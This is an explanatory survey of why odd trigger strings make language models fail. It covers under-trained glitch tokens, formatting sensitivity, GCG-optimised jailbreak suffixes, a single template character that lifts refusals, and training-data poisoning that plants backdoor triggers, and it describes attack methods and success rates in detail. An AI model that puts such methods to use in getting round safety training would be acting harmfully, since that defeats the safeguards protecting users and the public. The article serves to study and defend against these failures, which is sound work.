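# Why odd trigger tokens make language models fail, and how far such failures can be predicted

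## What trigger strings are and why they look arbitrary

A trigger string is a short piece of input that changes a language model's behaviour far more than its apparent meaning would suggest. It may be a single odd word, a misplaced punctuation mark, or a few dozen seemingly random characters. The best-known trigger strings get a chat model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Others only make the model repeat the wrong word or switch to German.

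Much of the apparent arbitrariness arises because people judge a string by reading it, while a language model computes with numbers that represent the text. Two strings that look equally meaningless to a reader can have very different numerical representations.

### From a question to the first word of an answer

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a 2025 description of how the company trains its models, includes a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display.

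A program called a tokeniser first cuts the question into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, taken from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, including fragments such as "ysics", which rarely turns up except at the end of "physics". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) went through these tokens one by one in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. Each token has an index number, and for each index the model stores a list of numbers, called the token's embedding (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2), which it uses in place of the spelling. These numbers are set during training. Tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings, as Rumbelow and Watkins found when they sorted the vocabulary into clusters.

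The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding and to which every layer adds something. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the step like this:

$$X_j^{(\ell)} = X_j^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(X_j^{(\ell-1)}\big) + Y_j^{(\ell)}$$

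Here $X_j^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. The last term, $Y_j^{(\ell)}$, is attention, the only operation by which one position takes in information from earlier ones. Leaving out some rescaling, it is a weighted sum:

$$Y_j^{(\ell)} = \sum_{i \le j} \sum_h A_{j,i}^{(\ell,h)}\, X_i^{(\ell-1)}\, W^{(\ell,h)}$$

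The index $i$ runs over the positions up to $j$, and $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the same operation. $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. $A$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much position $i$ contributes to position $j$. Within one head the weights add up to 1, so a token that gets a lot of weight leaves less for the others. Neither formula depends on whether the tokens make sense together.

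Software also places the user's question in a chat template before the model receives it. The template's fixed tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and standing instructions often come first. Each model has its own template, and developers train it on that exact format, as Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. The answer starts from the last template token. By the final layer, the residual stream at that position holds what attention has gathered from the question, and the model converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

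If that first token is "Sorry", a refusal usually follows, and if it is "Sure", an answer usually does. A string that shifts a few probabilities at this position can therefore change the whole reply.

### How developers train refusal

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and at that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then train it on human judgements of its answers, so that it becomes likely to refuse harmful requests. Next comes adversarial training, in which developers attack the model themselves and train it to resist those attacks. Some reasoning models also work through a written policy before answering. In an example OpenAI gives from its model o1, a user encoded a disallowed request and wrapped it in instructions to comply. The model decoded the request, identified the trick in its written reasoning, went through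 the relevant policy and refused.

A jailbreak is an input meant to get around such restrictions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats it as a failure of invariance, in which the model stops refusing when the surface of the prompt changes but the harmful intent stays the same. The paper tests training the model on pairs, a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it, until both get the same refusal. An earlier study, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), included adversarial prefixes and suffixes among the disguises.

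The boundary is hard to train because, as the firework question shows, someone planning a Fourth of July display and someone building a bomb can ask in identical words. Developers fit the boundary to a finite set of examples, and how the model will respond to inputs unlike any of them is unknown until someone tests them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. Newer training helps. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

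### Four kinds of trigger

Under-trained tokens are vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. A well-known harmless example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat it in early 2023, ChatGPT replied "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the text used to build the vocabulary contained material that the developers later left out of the training text. If so, the token was in the vocabulary, but training barely changed its embedding.

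Formatting changes use only ordinary tokens and alter just the layout of the prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a multiple-choice exam, MMLU, preceded by a few worked examples. They varied only the character separating the examples. Across 30 separators, accuracy varied by 18 to 29 percentage points in three small open models. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter version was no less sensitive to the choice of separator than the 8-billion one.

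These are extreme cases. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) was the first to measure the effect systematically. It found gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, but the median gap across tasks was 7.5. It also found that how well a format suits one model only weakly predicts how well it suits another, so there may be no format that is good in general.

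An automated search produces optimised suffixes. The attacker picks a target, usually that the answer should begin with some form of agreement, and a program repeatedly swaps tokens at the end of the request to make that beginning more probable. Rumbelow and Watkins put the same idea to innocent use, searching for inputs that would make a model produce one chosen word. Other researchers had similarly generated the picture that an image classifier scores highest as "goldfish", which has scales and fins all over it but does not show a goldfish. The search selects inputs for their effect on the output, so it doesn't favour readable ones unless someone adds readability to the target.

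A planted trigger works because someone has added documents to the training data in which a chosen phrase always precedes a certain behaviour, and the model learns the link. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, though it kept writing in English after similar-looking phrases. In a separate experiment, they planted a trigger that produces gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

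The word "arbitrary" covers several different situations. A planted phrase is arbitrary because the attacker could have chosen almost any other. An under-trained token is an accident of differences between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. An optimised suffix is far from arbitrary, because a search picked it from a huge number of candidates for its effect on one model. It looks random only to someone who cannot see what the search was measuring. Formatting is the hardest of the four to classify, because nobody set out to create the effect and the formats that work well vary between models.

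### Success rates, universality and transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define the attack success rate of a suffix $s$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(s) = \frac{n_{\text{jailbroken}}}{n_{\text{total}}},$$

the number of requests that the model wrongly answers with $s$ attached, divided by the number tested. Other researchers use the same name for the share of requests on which an attack method succeeds at all, with whatever strings and however many tries it takes.

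The number of tries matters enormously. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and an optimised suffix 31%. The first method had 392 tries per request and the suffix had one. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance grows to 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. (Some of those "harmful" requests were things like tips for using adult dating apps, so the 83% is partly soft.)

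Another program, called a judge, usually decides whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each have a true failure rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Unreadable suffixes may be especially prone to such errors, because they can make a model ramble and judges sometimes mistake rambling for compliance.

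A suffix's universality is how many requests it works on within one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each on a single request, and then tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The success rate defined by Ball and colleagues is the same quantity when the test covers many requests on one model.

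A string transfers when it works on a request or model it wasn't made for. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "transferable" only for attacks that carry over to other models, and calls an attack "universal" if it works across separate queries. Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for both. They also report that some suffixes fail on the request they were optimised for but succeed on others, which any theory has to explain.

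### Four questions, and what would answer them

"Why do these strings work?" can mean at least four things. Why did this string work on this model? Why do any such strings exist? Could someone have predicted this string without testing it on the model? Could someone have predicted the failure rate, such as how many requests in a thousand would get through, without identifying any string?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Whoever planted a trigger can explain completely why the phrase works, but an outsider would learn nothing from studying the phrase itself, because any other phrase would have worked as well. With repeated sampling, by contrast, once $p$ is known for a request, the formula above gives the chance of at least one failure in a hundred tries, but not which try will fail or why.

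A principled explanation, as opposed to a plausible story told afterwards, should name a cause and pass two tests. The effect should disappear when an experimenter removes the cause and return when the experimenter restores it, and the explanation should predict cases that weren't used to build it.

Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on 1,000 successful jailbreaks by blocking only the attention from the suffix to the closing tokens of the chat template, and the attacks consistently failed. They then copied the attention output at those template tokens from successful attempts into failed ones, and most of the failed attempts succeeded.

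The study by Lin and colleagues is a good small example for prediction, though it is now an old one. An error in another experiment led them to notice that adding one trivial character at the end of the chat template made the open model Vicuna 7B answer harmful requests, raising its rate of harmful answers from 3% to 100%. They counted six of the eight small open models they tested as vulnerable, which is a bit generous, since MPT's rate rose only from 15% to 21%.

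To find the cause, they tokenised 10,000 samples of ordinary web text with the models' tokenisers and checked what usually follows that character when it is a token by itself. It was most often a number, so the character may make the model start a numbered list of steps, which would mean answering the request instead of refusing. Many of the affected models did begin their replies with numerals, as this explanation would predict, and none did without the character. The character barely changed the next-token predictions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which kept refusing.

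In this case, there is a specific proposed cause and a prediction that came true. To test the cause, researchers could train a model on text in which the character comes before something else and see whether the effect disappears. Lin and colleagues also expected that searching for other tokens with a similar history in the training text would reveal another strong trigger. Listing candidates from the text alone, before running the model, would directly test whether such strings can be identified in advance.

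## Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Rumbelow and Watkins found their odd tokens by accident. They had sorted GPT's vocabulary into clusters, and to check that the clusters made sense, they looked up the token whose embedding was nearest the centre of each one, which should have been a typical member. The same few strange strings kept coming up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", and most of them didn't belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest.

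In GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, many of the strange tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257, which would put them near many cluster centres at once. In the largest version of GPT-2, they tended to lie as far from the average as possible. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens had the smallest embeddings, the ones closest to zero.

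To count the tokens that cause such failures, Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, with randomness turned off. It failed on a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens that both models had got wrong. They classed about 241 of these as "merely confused", because the token was a piece of a familiar word and ChatGPT supplied the rest, as when it repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so were "truly weird". Asked to repeat one of them, the GPT-3 model might reply that it couldn't hear, insult the user, spell out an unrelated word, or answer "You are a banana". For many of the tokens, the reply changed from one run to the next, which shouldn't happen with randomness off. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had such similar probabilities that rounding errors determined which one the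 model produced.

Many of the strings looked like leftover text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the strings had hardly appeared in the models' training data, but called this a partial explanation. Later posts on the forum LessWrong explained much of the rest. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contained each token. Most of the documented glitch tokens were rare there, and most of the rare tokens tested did glitch. Another post, *A new class of glitch tokens bpe subtoken artifacts bsa*, reports a source for almost every token on the 2023 list.

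### Why an unseen token stays untrained

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes as tokens and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. A string therefore gets its own token if it is frequent in the sample, even if every occurrence comes from one source.

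*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces some rarely seen tokens in StarCoder2's vocabulary to their sources, which was possible because the code model's developers published the text used to build its tokeniser. Several tokens came from a single document with very long variable names, and several Swiss German ones came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary also keeps the shorter tokens it merges into longer ones. For example, "TheNitrome" stays in GPT-2's vocabulary after the merge that creates "TheNitromeFan", although it may almost never occur without "Fan".

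The developers then train the model, often on different text. Leaving out some refinements, one training step changes the input embedding $E_i$ of token $i$ like this:

$$E_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,E_i - \eta\, g_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient, which measures how a change in $E_i$ would change the model's prediction error. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which many developers use to keep the numbers small by shrinking them slightly at each step. If token $i$ doesn't occur in the text for that step, then $g_i = 0$ and only weight decay changes the embedding. After $n$ such steps, the embedding is $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$ times its random starting value. It shrinks towards zero, or stays at its starting value if there is no weight decay. Either way, the embedding contains no information about the string, and the model can't use the spelling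 instead because it never receives it.

Something different happens at the output. To score a possible next token, the model compares the final residual stream $h$ with a second list of numbers for that token, its output embedding. Training adjusts every output embedding at every step, by an amount proportional to

$$-(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that token really came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, $y_i$ is always 0, so every update pushes it away from the model's typical final state. All unseen tokens get much the same push and end up pointing in a similar direction, with very low scores.

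Glitch tokens are hard to repeat because their input embeddings carry no information about which string to copy, and training has pushed down the score of the one correct output token.

If mismatched text is the cause, the same vocabulary should contain more under-trained tokens in a model whose training text differs more from the tokeniser's. Land and Bartolo's results fit this prediction. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the same collection of text on which they trained the model, and about 1% of its most suspicious tokens turned out to be badly under-trained. OLMo's developers reused the GPT-NeoX tokeniser but trained their model on different text, and the figure was 18%. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself. These models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled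 experiment.

### Listing the candidates from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this explanation into a detection method. They first set aside fragments of a single character and tokens that the tokeniser never produces from any text, because they couldn't test either kind with an ordinary prompt. They found the second kind by turning each token into text and back, and checking whether the same token came out.

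Next they score what is left. Where a model has separate input and output embeddings, the score is the length (norm) of the input embedding, $\lVert E_{\text{in},i}\rVert$. A value near zero makes the token a suspect. Some models, GPT-2 included, use one set of embeddings for both jobs. The constant push at the output then keeps unseen embeddings from simply fading, so Land and Bartolo look for the shared direction instead. They take a set $R$ of $m$ tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and average their embeddings:

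$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in R} E_{\text{out},k}$$

The score of any other token is its cosine distance from that average,

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out},i}\cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert E_{\text{out},i}\rVert\,\lVert \bar{u}\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Small values are suspicious.

The last step is a repetition test on the most suspicious 2% of tokens. Land and Bartolo wrote three repetitive prompts that make a model nearly certain to produce almost any normal token next. They count a token as confirmed under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% in all three.

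OLMo was the best model for checking the method, because its training text is public. The scores, which are computed from the weights before any token is tried in a prompt, tracked how often each token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude, so they measure exposure in general and not only in extreme cases. They also predicted failures very well. Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 failed, including 175 of the 993 tokens with the most suspicious scores. More than one in six of those 993 failed, against roughly one in 3,000 of the rest.

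Across 24 open models, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The counts ranged from 6 in Jamba to 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Gemma 7B has the same vocabulary as Gemma 2B but had only 800 such tokens, so the count doesn't depend on the vocabulary alone.

The method depends on how the developers trained the model. For example, the norm of the input embeddings was not useful for the first version of OLMo, which was trained without weight decay. Someone also has to choose the reference tokens by hand. The strict test misses tokens that pass three very repetitive prompts but still cause errors in normal use.

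Land and Bartolo then tested closed models, whose weights they couldn't see. Anthropic had published a tokeniser for Claude 2, so they looked in it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, as "TheNitrome" is. Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokeniser. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they already had a list of tokens from open models that share the vocabulary. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, and with the same kind of analysis they found new tokens that it mishandled, including phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

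### Detection and repair in newer models

Other detectors use different signs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in the embedding space. Another method, GlitchProber, uses the model's internal activity. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), glitch tokens produce markedly different attention patterns and activity in the middle layers. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, objected that predefined patterns adapt poorly from one model to another, so they search for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about the next token. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is large when the probability is spread over many tokens.

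Recent models still have glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested ten open models by asking each one to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that measure, glitch tokens made up 11.9% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B, 13.8% in Gemma 4 31B and 19.5% in an older Mistral model.

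These lists use a broader definition of failure, so they don't show a tenfold rise since 2024. Between 15% and 29% of the listed tokens failed only at counting characters, which is weak evidence of under-training. Even on repetition alone, 7% to 10% of each vocabulary failed, but the test was a single plain request with no room for error, so it also catches the "merely confused" fragments. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens for Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 11,733 repetition failures for its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap must come from the definition.

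*GlitchPatch* also describes a repair that comes close to removing the cause while leaving everything else alone. The same characters can usually be split into tokens in several ways, so Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives the smaller pieces. This fixed 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke normal tokens. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokeniser can no longer assemble "Infrastructure".

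They then left the tokeniser alone and replaced only the glitch tokens, each with the split that had worked best in trials. On separate test prompts, this fixed 85% on average. The letters and the weights stayed the same, so the choice of token must have caused most of those failures. A rival method, which mixes the embeddings of normal neighbours into those of glitch tokens, fixed 58%. This is more direct evidence that the embedding is at fault, at least for a good part of the failures.

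It is harder to say how much this matters for refusals. Tang and colleagues put random glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and 23% of the replies were unsafe. They don't report a rate for the same requests without the glitch token, so the 23% alone is weak evidence that the tokens contributed. The rate fell to 6% after the repair, which suggests that they did. In an earlier paper from the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop, from an average unsafe rate of 96% before repair to 3% after. They also found that the tokens carried over to models with different tokenisers. The simple account doesn't easily explain this, since a string that is one under-trained token in one model may be several ordinary tokens in another.

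### One character at the end of the template

The failure in the single-character study by Lin and colleagues seems closely related. Their explanation is that the added character leads the model to produce a number, and so to start a list instead of refusing. This depends on a side effect of tokenisation. Tokenisers merge common characters into longer tokens, so even a very common character rarely stands alone in tokenised text, and when it does, it is in unusual places. With five of the six tokenisers they checked, a number followed the lone character at least 96% of the time, but with Falcon's it did so only 53% of the time. Numbered lists are also a common format for helpful answers, appearing in about 27% of the replies in a large collection of chatbot conversations with refusals filtered out.

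The version published in 2025 has results for nine small models, all from 2023 and 2024. The last column gives the share of replies to harmful requests that began with a number when the character was present. Without the character, no reply from any model began with a number.

| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | Harmful answers, character added | Replies opening with a number |
|---|---|---|---|
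| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% | 82% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 7B | 1% | 92% | 0% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% | 97% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Large models were also affected. The rate rose from 22% to 79% in Mixtral and from 0% to 37% in Qwen2-72B. The same character had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a different one raised the rate from 0% to 28% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

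The last column of the table is a problem for the explanation, because only three of the seven affected models started with numbers. The original Llama went from 1% to 92% without ever doing so.

Other results in the preprint by Lin and colleagues also count against this explanation. They ran an automated search for other single tokens that work on Vicuna, and the five tokens that the search picked most often each raised the rate, to between 12% and 81%. In web text split by Vicuna's tokeniser, such tokens mostly come before letters, not numbers. They also tried the characters that occur most often inside longer tokens, nearly all of which are plain letters. With these characters, MPT gave a non-refusal at least 99% of the time, though it had barely reacted to the original character. Lin and colleagues concede that this kind of frequency is "not the whole story".

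A simpler explanation, which covers more of the cases, is that the added character acts as the first character of the answer because it sits exactly where the answer begins. An answer that has to continue from a stray "g" is unlikely to open with "I'm sorry". The position test fits this explanation, since in Vicuna the rate stayed at 3% when the character was placed at the start of the template, or before or after the user's question. What usually follows the character in web text may still determine what the model writes instead of a refusal.

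Lin and colleagues also ran something close to a test of the cause. They trained two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, putting the character in front of the examples for one copy. When the character was added at test time, that copy gave harmful answers 23% of the time, against 99% for the other. Other punctuation still drew harmful answers from the copy trained with the character. So what the model has learned to write after the character clearly matters, and a little training can change it. The experiment doesn't show that the original behavior came from web text, because the retraining also made the odd template familiar. Llama 2 is immune for a similar reason. It already starts every answer with that character, so adding it by hand changes nothing and the model still refuses.

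They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the last position has to attend to a few earlier positions to recognise a harmful request. Under mild conditions, there is always a vector $s$ that scores zero against all of those positions and very high against itself. When placed at the end, $s$ receives nearly all the attention, leaving those positions with less than any chosen $\varepsilon$. The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a vector exists, not that any token in the vocabulary has an embedding near it.

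To calculate these success rates, Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, even gibberish. They checked 80 replies by hand and agreed with the count on 74, but noticed that characters other than the original one produced more gibberish. This probably inflated the near-perfect scores for letters in MPT.

### What the list of candidates leaves open

The cause of failure is known for under-trained tokens, and anyone with the weights can identify the tokens likely to cause trouble, but they can't predict from this what the model will do with each one. In a 2023 thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one contributor compared several OpenAI models on "SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute", text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", and models outside the GPT-3.5 family did something else.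 The replies were consistent enough for the contributor to use them to work out which models came from the same base. The behaviour is therefore a fixed property of one set of weights, and it can change whenever the weights do. Rumbelow and Watkins noted that, within a couple of weeks, ChatGPT went from repeating "Smartstocks" as "Followers" to repeating it as "406".

Training shapes a model's response to a token through the errors the model makes on text that contains it. These tokens hardly appeared in the training text, so training did not select the replies they trigger. The later layers still turn the leftover embedding into some output, but whether that is a wrong noun, an insult or a lapse in refusal depends on numbers that training never adjusted for that purpose. Land and Bartolo's scores rank tokens by how little training they had, not by how much harm they do.

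Most jailbreak suffixes don't depend on under-trained tokens. Automated searches sometimes pick one up, and Land and Bartolo recognised several of the under-trained tokens they found from earlier work on steering Llama 2. But if a developer filtered out or re-split every under-trained token in the vocabulary, the letters that broke MPT's refusals would work exactly as before. So would planted phrases and badly chosen separators, which can consist entirely of tokens the model has seen constantly. Those triggers cause failures because of where a token appears or what it appears next to, which makes them much harder to list. A computer can check 50,257 tokens one at a time, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, but the same vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

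## How automated search produces unreadable strings

Because nobody can try $10^{94}$ suffixes one by one, an automated search starts from a single string and improves it through many small changes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method for chat models. Researchers have since used the same search for harmless purposes, such as getting a trivia answer from a model, and most of the close study of the strings comes from those experiments.

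### The score and the swaps

The attacker wants the reply to open with agreement, so GCG scores a suffix by how improbable such an opening still is. For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and an opening made of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the score is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(t_k \mid x, s, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

A lower score is better for the attacker. With natural logarithms, an opening with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 9.2, and one with a probability of one in two scores 0.7. The opening has to restate the request as well as agree to it, because a suffix that told the model to ignore the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely, without getting the attacker an answer to the request.

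The program can't adjust a token slightly, as training adjusts a weight, because there is nothing halfway between two entries in the vocabulary. It can estimate what a swap would do, though. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ changes the input there from the embedding $E_a$ to $E_b$, so the score changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot \nabla_{X_i} L.$$

The last factor is the gradient of the score at that position. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every position, and ranking the whole vocabulary then takes little more than a multiplication. The estimate is crude because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and two tokens usually have quite different embeddings. So the program runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the string with the lowest actual score, and repeats the process with that string.

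These ideas are older than GCG, as Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) recount in *Prompts have evil twins*. HotFlip (2018) used the gradient to find the swap most likely to make a classifier misjudge a text's sentiment. AutoPrompt (2020) added a few trigger tokens to a prompt and shortlisted several replacements for each. GCG does much the same with a suffix.

### Why the results are unreadable

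This score includes no term for readability, and far more strings are gibberish than readable. The Llama tokeniser has 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even on the generous assumption that someone writing sensible text could choose among 100 tokens at every step, only $10^{40}$ of these would be readable, or one in every $10^{50}$.

Readable strings may well be more likely to work than unreadable ones, since the model learned from readable text. But each would have to be $10^{50}$ times as likely to work for readable strings to make up even half of the working ones.

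Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, describe the problem as a missing term. Given an answer $a$, the probability that a question $q$ led to it is, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\, P(q).$$

GCG searches for a string $q$ that makes the answer as probable as possible, and ignores how likely anyone is to write $q$. A test of this used 371 trivia questions, with several methods trying to reconstruct each question from its answer using a small Llama model. Plain GCG found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but they had almost no fluency.

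They then added the missing term to GCG's score, but searches from random starts still produced gibberish, so the term's absence can't be the whole explanation. The strings became much more fluent only when the search began from a readable question, generated by a second model trained to work backwards from answers. A different procedure, a sampler that can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, gave the most readable results. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", though some of its other questions were barely grammatical. The sampler also began from readable questions and rejected about 98% of the edits it tried, so some of the fluency probably came from those starting questions.

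The search method therefore matters as well as the score. A program that swaps one token at a time usually has to pass through broken sentences to get from one sensible sentence to another, and GCG's score does not reward repairing them.

*ADAPT* (2026) measured how much chance affects the search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. GCG's results varied widely between runs even when the starting text was identical, because it samples its candidate swaps at random. The choice of starting text also had some influence, but model-generated text beat random tokens in only 62% of the configurations.

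On an easy task, the starting string may hardly affect the success rate. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used a variant of GCG to find suffixes that make a model reply in German. One set of runs started from a meaningless row of letters and the other from a plain request for German. On 30 prompts, the success rates were identical for two of the four models. For the other two, the runs that started from the plain request succeeded on one or two fewer prompts. The paper attributes this to the search changing tokens independently, without preserving the coherence of the starting text.

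Any published suffix is one of a great many that the same program could have produced. Some of its tokens are there because of where the search began and which swaps it happened to try, so a theory of why such strings work shouldn't have to explain every token.

### Evil twins

A jailbreak suffix only has to produce one kind of opening. Melamed and colleagues set a harder target in 2023. They took ordinary prompts and looked for unreadable ones that lead to the same whole range of replies, which they called "evil twins". To measure how far a candidate $p$ is from the original prompt $p^*$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

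$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

This quantity is the average drop in the log-probability of the model's replies $d$ to the original prompt when the candidate replaces that prompt. It is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with 0.2. A candidate that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of

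$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.23 - 0.14 = 0.09.$$

A candidate that reverses the two probabilities scores 0.83. Neither calculation uses the wording of the prompts, so a string of symbols that produced the right probabilities would be a perfect twin.

Real prompts have too many possible replies to list, so the researchers sampled 100 from the model. The first term in the formula is the same for every candidate prompt, so it can be ignored. The task is then to find the prompt that makes those 100 replies most probable, which GCG can do.

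For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. When the original was "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which a person would accept as nearly equivalent. GPT-4's version had a divergence of 16.3, while the search found a string of broken words, including "stars", that scored 4.4. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that a typical reply was about 80 times less probable after the search's string than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's version. These factors multiply across all the tokens of a reply, so the difference at each token is much smaller.

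Across 100 prompts, the twins came closer than GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time when the search started from one of those guesses. This comparison favors the twins, because the search had GPT-4's work to improve on. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the twins came closer 54% of the time, so gibberish can do about as well as a sensible paraphrase.

The final string also keeps parts of the text the search started from. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search from arbitrary tokens produced a string containing the Spanish for "when", the word "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian for "used". Another search, which started from a GPT-4 suggestion about the 1945 bombing of Hiroshima, produced a string that still contained "first ever atomic", most of "Hiroshima" and a stray "19".

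Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the twins readable. Penalizing improbable text removed many of the strange tokens but usually made the twin match the original less closely. Removing about 15,000 tokens that don't appear in ordinary English had no statistically significant effect on the match, so the exotic characters can't be essential. The remaining 17,000 tokens still allow more than $10^{84}$ different 20-token strings, which left the search many other unreadable strings to choose from.

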